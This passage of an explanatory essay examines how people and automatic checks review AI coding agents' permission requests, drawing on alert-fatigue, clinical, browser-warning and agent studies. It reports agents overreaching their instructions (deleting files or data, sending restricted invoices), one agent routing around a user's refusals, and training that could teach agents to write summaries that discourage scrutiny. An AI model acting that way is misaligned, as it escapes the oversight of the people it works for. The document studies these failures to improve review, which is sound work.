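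Herley's example is an attack that hits 1% of users each year, and each victim loses ten hours. Averaged over all users, the loss is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes more than one second a day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

The argument depends heavily on how many warnings there are for each harmful request. If the reviewer in the database example needs five minutes to check each of the 200 warnings, checking them all takes about 17 hours, or just under 3 hours for each of the 6 harmful requests. Losing a customer table would cost the company far more than 3 hours of the reviewer's pay, so the checking is worthwhile. If there were 20,000 warnings for the same 6 harmful requests, finding each one would take about 280 hours, and the company might do better to drop the warning.

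One reply to Herley is that the reviewer spends the five minutes, but the company and its customers bear the loss if the data disappears. Skipping the check may therefore make sense for a busy reviewer even when it is bad for everyone else. Herley's calculation adds up the time of all users and does not settle this conflict of interest.

Another reply is that people do not ignore warnings the way the theory predicts. The prescribers in Alabama overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often as other alerts, though someone weighing the pros and cons would pay more attention to warnings about severe harm. The students in the app experiment refused risky apps more often when the warning's appearance kept changing, though such a person would not care what color a warning was.

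Herley's argument is more convincing as a criticism of whoever issues the warnings. A company that sends its reviewers thousands of false alarms can hardly blame them for no longer checking. But once reviewers have stopped checking, there is little reason to expect them to notice the few warnings that matter.

### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

In the database example, 194 of the 200 warnings are false alarms, so a reviewer who never made a mistake would override 97% of the warnings. That is above the 49% to 96% range from hospitals. A reviewer who approved everything without reading would override 100%, only three points more, so the override rate mostly reflects how many false alarms the rule produces.

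In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed an alert tested in a trial for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when a primary care doctor opened the patient's chart, and suggested a drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept it, postpone it to the next visit, or give a reason for overriding it. The researchers call this a hard stop, though the doctor could always proceed without following the suggestions.

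The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. When they overrode it, their most common reasons were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors had read the alert and had clinically appropriate reasons to wait.

That may be right, but the doctors chose these reasons from a short list, and a doctor in a hurry could have clicked any of them. The physicians in Alabama admitted to doing something similar. The typed comments are better evidence, because a doctor who writes that the patient once had a dangerous swelling from the suggested type of drug has clearly read the alert. Less reassuring comments included the letter "x" and a complaint in capital letters about an alert that prevented the doctor from starting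 a visit.

The trial also had a comparison group whose doctors never saw the alert, which provides stronger evidence than any of the stated reasons. Doctors who received the alert ordered the recommended care in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% in the comparison group, and blood pressure fell more among their patients. Some doctors had apparently dismissed the alert and then acted on it later by other means, and these cases would be recorded as failures in a log of overrides.

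Other alerts have worked despite frequent overrides. Of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 84% reported that alerts improved prescribing. This share probably overstates how often alerts help, since most of the studies were weak. Among the 13 randomized trials, only 8 found an improvement.

Accepting a warning doesn't prove that someone thought about it. In the blood pressure trial, Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seems to have ordered a drug from the alert by mistake. One patient noticed an unfamiliar medicine on a visit summary and asked about it. Someone reviewing database requests could also reject one after a warning without reading the request, and the log would make the warning look effective.

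### Telling fatigue from judgment in a log

An approval log can still reveal fatigue if it records more than the decisions. The easiest addition is reading time, which the software can measure as how long a request is on the screen before the reviewer decides. A reviewer who approves a page of commands in two seconds has not read it.

Longer times are harder to interpret. In the study by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds were wandering took slightly longer to decide correctly that a target was absent. In *No stone unturned*, people searched by rotating virtual cubes, and they missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they answered no faster. A short time doesn't always mean carelessness either, because an experienced reviewer recognizes routine requests quickly. Reading time can therefore identify requests that nobody read, but it can't show that someone read the others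 carefully.

A company can find out what reviewers miss by planting invented harmful requests among real requests and counting how many the reviewers stop. The software must keep a planted request from running even if a reviewer approves it.

Many countries require airports to do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects the image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveler's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was not real. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard have to take more training.

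The company should scatter the planted requests through normal work. If it presented them all in one test, the reviewer would expect harmful requests and probably do better than usual, as the radiologists did when they read all their cases in one sitting.

A company also needs a fair number of planted cases to draw conclusions. If a reviewer stops 12 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Combining several months of results would narrow this range, but it would also hide any change during those months.

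Planting cases changes the behavior it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a rare letter, and added 50 extra trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. The students then found more of the real targets. In another experiment with two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the extra trials had contained the matching letter. So if a company plants only deletions, its reviewers may get better at spotting deletions but not other harmful commands, such as one that sends customer data to a stranger. The measured catch rate would then be too high for everything except deletions.

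*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better at improving detection than double screening, in which two people read each scan.

The log can also show how a reviewer changes over a session. In the brain-scanning study by Vance and colleagues, attention fell during each session and partly recovered by the next day. In the field experiment, students were more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of at least a day. If a reviewer's catch rate on planted requests falls through the day and rises again by the next morning, habituation or tiredness is a likely cause, and shorter sessions might help. If reading time falls but the catch rate holds steady, the reviewer has probably just become faster.

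If a reviewer's catch rate is low from the first request of the morning, it needs an explanation other than fatigue. The reviewer may have stopped believing the warnings, in which case cutting false alarms would help, or may not know what a harmful command looks like, in which case training would help. The company should also check that the mix of requests stays the same throughout the day before drawing conclusions from changes in the reviewer's decisions. If developers save their riskiest changes for the afternoon, even a fully alert reviewer's decisions will look different then.

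## How people respond when AI agents ask for approval

Anthropic has tested how well people supervise a coding agent by planting dangerous requests among real ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for Anthropic and had them work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was about.

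People refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only 6 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

### Fatigue and low stakes

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation during the session would produce this decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. If they had maintained their early catch rate, the overall rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%. Some testers may have learned to click "approve" long before they joined the study.

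Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic's announcement does not describe how the vendor chose when to show the command. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

A bigger problem is that the testers worked on code that wasn't theirs. They would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, and they could reasonably assume the vendor had made the environment safe. A developer whose own customers depend on a database has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual, which would make the real catch rate even lower.

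Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Its announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Chance is less of a concern because, with 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points.

### When dangerous requests are common

People do much better in tests where a large share of the requests are harmful. In a study by Yan, 34 people approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and people blocked 60% of these. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers were given 12 requests each, half of them malicious. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, stopped 45%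 of the malicious ones.

The largest collection of approval decisions comes from an online game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026) analyzed about 409,000 of these decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*.

| Test | Harmful share of requests | Share of harmful requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 14% |
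| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Wauters's game | About 34% | About 66% |

The gap between Anthropic's testers and everyone else is consistent with people missing rare targets more often. But the tests differ in other ways, including the type of harm and what the participants knew. The game's players had chosen to play, knew that threats were coming and lost points for missing them.

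The players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time, and only 21% of them caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A reviewer that suspicious at work would constantly hold up the agent. The game's catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how a company's own reviewers would perform, who might see one harmful request in a hundred.

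### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Earlier in 2026, it put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of reflexive approval, because harmful requests may be rare.

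The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything they see. They may be more likely to read plans than commands because plans describe a whole piece of work and come up less often. But users can reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, so the 39% rate doesn't show that they are good at noticing danger.

People who use AI agents say they sort requests by how risky they look. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, and they could choose more than one answer.

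| What practitioners said | Share |
|---|---|
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |

Sorting requests this way saves time and works as long as harmful requests look different from harmless ones. The request to delete the phone-number column should stand out because it deletes production data, but a harmful request to run a familiar script might not.

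Time pressure and repeated requests can make people less careful. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and not reading any of it. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, saying, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is more than a third. Nearly half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Anthropic's testers unless the practitioners are unusually diligent or overestimate how carefully they read. The practitioners may well be unusual, because the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and online communities, where people with strong views about agents are more likely to volunteer.

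### Prompts that leave out the answer

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful request if the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Confirmed harm was described in 158 of the reports, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative.

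Most prompts show the command and leave the user to work out what it will do to their files. That can be difficult when the command is long, and impossible when a short command starts a script, because the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. The agents were often no better informed than the users. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent had carried on as if nothing was wrong.

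In other cases the harm depends on something that happened several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24% when volunteers' screens also showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the steps.

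Practitioners also want to know whether they can undo an action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. But one interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The researchers conclude that people consider whether they can recover as well as the type of action, and recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back.

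The agent in the database example left this field blank, but the file-damage reports suggest that the information would be useful. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took considerable effort to reverse, and 40% involved at least some permanent loss. A reviewer who knew in advance which actions could cause permanent loss could spend their time on those.

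A refusal can also be unclear. One practitioner turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Users often want the agent to look for another route, for example if it can finish the task without touching confidential data. Salerno and colleagues suggest giving people separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

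### Turning the prompts off

Many people let AI agents act without asking for approval. Zhong and colleagues found this in 80 of the 105 reports where review played a part, though a few of those 80 also involved an uninformative prompt. So in most of the 105 cases, better wording on the approval screen would have made no difference, because nobody would have seen it.

Anthropic's usage data suggests that this is common:

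- About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.
- 62% of users have either used this bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.
- In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

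Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A user may write such a rule to avoid repeatedly approving the same harmless test, without thinking about what else it allows. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip its check.

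Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's data shows that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, users go from interrupting about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble.

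That may be a sensible way to supervise work that is easy to reverse, but it does not protect against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Practitioners also differ in how closely they watch agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little monitoring.

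The file-damage reports can't show how risky it is to turn off approval prompts. People post about disasters but rarely about sessions where nothing went wrong, so nobody knows how many sessions without prompts ended well. Some users also turn prompts off only in an isolated environment where the agent can do little harm. Others may be less protected than they think. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm reached files outside the project the agent was working on.

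### Standing rules and the appeal of "ask"

People could in principle get fewer prompts and keep control by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished travel plans. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other 7 went beyond it (overreach).

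One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model let 8 actions run and passed 10 to the person, including all 7 cases of overreach. The last group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Permission design | People | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked |
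|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with standing rules blocked the least. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, a statistically reliable difference. Its rate was also about 15 points lower than under automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

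The standing rules let few overreaching actions through. In the group that used them, the assistant overreached 245 times. "Allow" rules let 15 of these actions run, and "never" rules blocked 31. People were prompted about the other 199 because they had chosen "ask", and they approved 133 of them (67%). People who reviewed every action individually let through only 40%.

Some of this difference probably comes from who saw the prompts. Anyone firmly opposed to an assistant reading their messages could have chosen "never", which left more permissive people to answer the question. But that can't explain the whole difference, because even if people had seen and refused all 46 of the actions that their rules settled, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

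Yan's data does not show why people were so lenient. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, so they took a prompt as a sign that the system was working. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that blocked the least.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules because most of the categories were too broad for a single answer. The spending category, for example, covered both a $35 airport ride that the user had requested and a lounge pass that they had not. Under "allow", the agent would have bought both, and under "never", the user would have been left without a ride. Before the simulated day, people judged two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 cases they gave the two examples different answers, and in 53 of those they then chose "ask" as the rule.

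Private information was different, because nothing in the task required the assistant to read bank records or messages. "Never" would have blocked only access the assistant didn't need, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", while 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". They could not have known what would come up that day, and "ask" let them decide when it did.

People could also change their minds when prompted. In 56 cases, a prompt concerned a kind of overreach that the person had earlier said the assistant should never commit, and people approved 24 of these. Some may have had good reasons, since a $12 insurance policy can look more attractive when it is offered than it did in a questionnaire.

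The study used imaginary money and lasted about 11 minutes, which was too short for the standing rules to save much time. The standing-rules group took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent setting up the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action, but the difference was not reliable. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the first round of random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

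At the company with the customer database, a rule to "ask before deleting anything" would still leave the reviewer to judge every deletion with no more information than before. A rule against deleting a column unless the request names a recent backup would block some deletions in advance, and the reviewer would know about the backup when judging the rest.

### Letting a program decide

If people approve most of what they see, a company might prefer to let software decide. Claude Code is moving this way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283, where it is available. In a blog post about the tester study, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that automatic mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous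 commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the sessions for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

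These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm, and the monitoring flagged all 24 in both. If it flagged 1,000 sessions in total in automatic mode and 380 with manual approval, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the two modes were equally safe. (These session counts are invented.) Users also chose their own mode and may have used it for different work, and the AI grader may have made mistakes. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it is much weaker evidence.

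The automatic check did worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), for example, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

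Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when a task's limits were unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave the agents jobs such as deleting old files or branches (separate lines of work in a project), and knew exactly which ones each agent was allowed to touch.

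| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The sample for Claude Code is small, so its true miss rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Each product's check also evaluated a different set of actions, those proposed by its own agent, so the table is not a fair ranking.

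These results are consistent with the 89% from the tester study because the tasks were different. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the only problem with a deletion could be that the files belonged to a coworker, and the user's request had not said whose files the agent could delete. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

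When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating its limits, the checks missed 8% to 26% of the same actions, compared with 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test. They also blocked fewer authorized actions. The agents proposed nothing out of scope when they repeated 384 tasks with the limits stated. Stronger AI models did not reliably help without that sentence. Switching to a stronger model seemed to improve Claude Code's check, but only because the model often refused to answer and the software treated every refusal as a block.

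A sentence stating the limits of a task is a kind of safety declaration, but the user provides it at the start, whereas the agent would make a declaration at each step. A company could require such a sentence before the agent begins work, but it would have to be accurate. The sentences in this test came from the same rules the researchers used to mark the answers, and most users could not write ones as accurate.

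A human reviewer may know these limits even if nobody has written them down. The developer who asked the agent to tidy up the customer records probably knows whether the sales team still uses the phone numbers, while an automatic check can only produce a guess. Yang and colleagues did not show the same actions to people, so it is unclear how often this knowledge would lead a reviewer to refuse. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is good advice for users who read the requests carefully, but few of the testers seem to have done so.

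### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who lets an agent do the work gets less practice at it and becomes less able to notice when the agent goes wrong. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "irony of automation": the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

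A night's rest can relieve the fatigue of a review session, but it doesn't restore skills lost through disuse. A reviewer who has not written a database command for two years may no longer recognize a dangerous one, even when rested.

Approvals can also affect the agents, because companies often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals may teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later reviewers less likely to look closely. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about software that learns a user's preferences from past decisions. A user who clicks "allow" fifty times may only be in a hurry, so those clicks may not reflect the user's preferences.

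Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of keeping reviewers alert. Developers could have an agent finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so the reviewer makes fewer and better-informed decisions. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also stop rewarding people for the quantity of their output, and assign the review to someone who does not benefit from a quick approval. In the database example, someone other than the developer who wants the job finished by Friday would decide whether to approve the deletion.

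Some of the paper's proposals involve monitoring reviewers, for instance by tracking how long they spend on each request. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data for other purposes. Monitoring could also backfire if reviewers learn to leave a request open for thirty seconds before approving it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions, which requires following a multi-step plan while the agent carries it out. They partly agree with the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but note that explanations can be wrong or create false confidence, and that a better interface cannot fix an exhausting work schedule. They also argue that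 expecting well-behaved AI to make human oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

The evidence on how people adapt is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which may mean they have learned when to step in. But a third of the practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Neither finding is good evidence about whether people lose the skills they need to judge a request.

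Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiments, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, people's accounts of their own experience, and early studies of tasks such as writing essays with AI. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants each took part in only one session, so those studies can't settle the question either. A company could learn more by planting test requests in the same reviewers' work for a year or longer and comparing people who still write database commands themselves with people who only approve them.

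## Designing warnings and approval screens that people read

A company that wants to keep a soft requirement can try to make its warnings harder to ignore. The best evidence on how much this can help comes from web browsers, whose makers can show different warnings to huge numbers of people and count how many go ahead anyway.

### Override rates in Firefox and Chrome

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Google Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. Malware warnings appear for sites that may infect the computer, phishing warnings for sites that may trick visitors into giving away passwords, and certificate warnings when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity.

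| Warning | Override rate in Firefox | Override rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six rates in the table are less than half the rate in an earlier laboratory study, where 15 of 22 people quickly dismissed a certificate warning without reading it. Earlier laboratory studies had made warnings look almost useless, but people in a laboratory may feel safe or want to finish the task. In a later study, over 40% said the setting had influenced them.

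Accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the types of warning. Google's list of malware and phishing sites is rarely wrong, while a website owner's mistake can easily trigger a certificate warning. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research that found such mistakes on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. An override rate of 70% may therefore include many sensible decisions, and the browsers did not record which warnings were about real attacks.

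Chrome users overrode certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a difference that accuracy can't explain. The two warnings looked different, but the browsers also behaved differently. Chrome completely blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, if it could not confirm their identity. People would probably have heeded many warnings about those sites, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that the absence of these warnings could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Firefox also saved an override permanently by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning. If someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning, this counts as one override out of two warnings in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome.

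### Pictures and extra clicks

Google tested whether design was responsible. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven certificate warnings and measured 130,754 responses over ten days in August 2013. Three versions added a picture to Chrome's usual warning. The researchers hoped a drawn face looking at the user would encourage caution, because images of watching eyes had made people cooperate more in other experiments.

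| Warning shown in Chrome | Override rate |
|---|---|
| Usual warning | 67.9% |
| With a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Same copy without its picture | 55.9% |
| Same copy in Google's corporate style | 55.8% |

The pictures and the corporate style made almost no difference. Copying Firefox's warning lowered the rate by 12 points. The researchers attributed the drop to the warning's wording, layout or default choice. Novelty is a less likely explanation, because the rate stayed steady over the ten days and did not change among people who saw the warning again.

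The copied warning also took two clicks to override instead of one, but 98% of the people who made the first click made the second. Firefox's real warning then added a pop-up with details of the error, where about 15% of people turned back. An extra step may work only if it gives people something new to consider, or at least takes some effort. In an approval workflow, a second "Are you sure?" button is unlikely to stop many harmful requests.

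Including that pop-up, the researchers estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers.

### Making the safe choice prominent

Google then redesigned the warning. The button for going back to safety was now bright blue, and the link for continuing was plain gray text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The warning's text was also much shorter and avoided technical terms. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the text and the design separately in *Improving SSL Warnings*.

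| Text | Design | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 67.9% |
| New | New, gray background | 41.7% |
| New | New, yellow background | 46.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the design. After Google released the gray version to everyone, overrides fell from 63% to 38%, and were still at 39% several months later.

People did not understand the new warning much better, however. The researchers collected 7,537 survey responses about the new text and the existing texts of four browsers, including Chrome. In one question, they asked what might happen if people ignored the warning while checking their email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. After reading Chrome's old text, 38% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 49% after reading the new text, which is about what random guessing would produce. When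 the question was about a bank's website, 18% correctly identified the data at risk, whichever of the two texts they had read.

So the redesign mainly persuaded people to turn back without helping them judge whether they should. That may be acceptable for a browser, since most people can do without one website, but in an approval workflow it could also stop a lot of useful work. Suppose a similar redesign led the reviewer in the database example to stop 58% of flagged requests instead of 31%, for harmful and harmless requests alike. Of the 200 flagged requests, the reviewer would stop about 3.5 of the 6 harmful ones instead of 1.9, but would also wrongly refuse 113 harmless ones instead of 60.

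Part of the improvement may not reflect a decision. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that some people might have missed the "Advanced" link and thought they couldn't continue, or switched to another browser. They found no complaints about this in Chrome's help center, but they couldn't count these people.

Better wording may still help if it addresses a specific misunderstanding. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 people just after they had seen a real warning. They found that people ignored warnings for many reasons, which varied with the situation, and that no single problem, such as habituation, was dominant.

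Familiarity is one of these reasons. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analyzed 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome for *Your Reputation Precedes You*. People overrode 25.4% of the warnings for sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those for new sites. In a survey, people said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realize that attackers can break into reputable sites. A reviewer might likewise trust an agent that has behaved well for months. A warning could explain what is different this time, for example that the agent usually works on a copy of the database but this command would change the production version.

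### Fewer repeated warnings

Repeating a warning an hour after a reviewer has judged it a false alarm may only teach them to ignore it, but if the software never repeats it, a mistaken override becomes permanent. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, tested this trade-off on 1.6 million certificate warnings by varying how long Chrome remembered an override.

| How long Chrome remembered an override | Override rate | Changed their mind at the next warning |
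|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| One day | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 33.2% | 17.4% |
| One week | 30.1% | 20.6% |
| One month | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 24.7% | 25.9% |

The last column covers people who had overridden a warning and saw it again after Chrome forgot their decision. Weinberger and Felt treat a change of mind as a sign that the earlier override was a mistake, although the person may just have been distracted. Google chose to have Chrome remember decisions for one week. After launch, the override rate was 28.2%, and 18.2% of people changed their minds.

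Much of the fall in overrides may come from Chrome no longer repeating warnings that a person always overrides. Those overrides disappear from the count even if the person pays no more attention to the remaining warnings. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real gain in attention, but it does show that Chrome could leave out many warnings without a large increase in people changing their minds.

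Google's limits on exceptions would also suit an approval workflow. Chrome ties each exception to one site and one faulty certificate, and deletes it if the site later presents a valid certificate. The company with the customer database could let a reviewer's acceptance of a missing answer last for a week, but only for one exact command on one test database. If a later request included the answer, the software would cancel the exception, and the next missing answer would trigger a warning again.

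### Ranking prompts and making some of them quiet

Software can also show routine prompts quietly and save interruptions for important ones. Chrome does this when websites ask to send notifications or learn the user's location. The usual "loud" prompt opens a box. A "quiet" prompt is a small label beside the address bar that shrinks to an icon, and the "quietest" prompt is an icon from the start.

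*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic et al., 2024) describes how Chrome decides how prominently to show a site's permission request. Sites whose requests people almost always turn down get the quietest prompt. For other sites, Chrome uses a quiet prompt if a small AI model predicts from the user's recent decisions that they are very unlikely to agree. In a sample of over 20 million requests from June 2023, Chrome used the model for 43% of notification requests and showed a quiet prompt for 96% of those. More than 99% of the model's predictions that people would not agree were correct.

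In a survey of about 13,100 users, 51% said they had not noticed the quiet prompt. This is a success for Chrome because the website gets no access unless the user agrees. Android Authority reports that Chrome 155 will also replace the prominent notification request on Android phones with a smaller one that lets people keep browsing.

A warning that doesn't interrupt people is much riskier when ignoring it lets the action go ahead. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment in which Serge Egelman and others sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's non-interrupting warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. These differences are large, although the groups were small.

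A company can therefore safely put a low-priority request in a quiet queue, since the agent has to wait until someone approves it. But a small notice about a missing declaration beside a large "Approve" button is risky, because a reviewer who overlooks the notice approves the deletion.

Chrome's model learns what users usually decide, but a tired reviewer's approvals would be a poor guide to risk. A company would do better to rank requests by how much damage they could do and whether it can undo them. It should also reserve the most striking color for the worst cases. Google kept red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings because frequent false alarms about certificates could otherwise lead users to distrust these more reliable warnings.

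### Defaults

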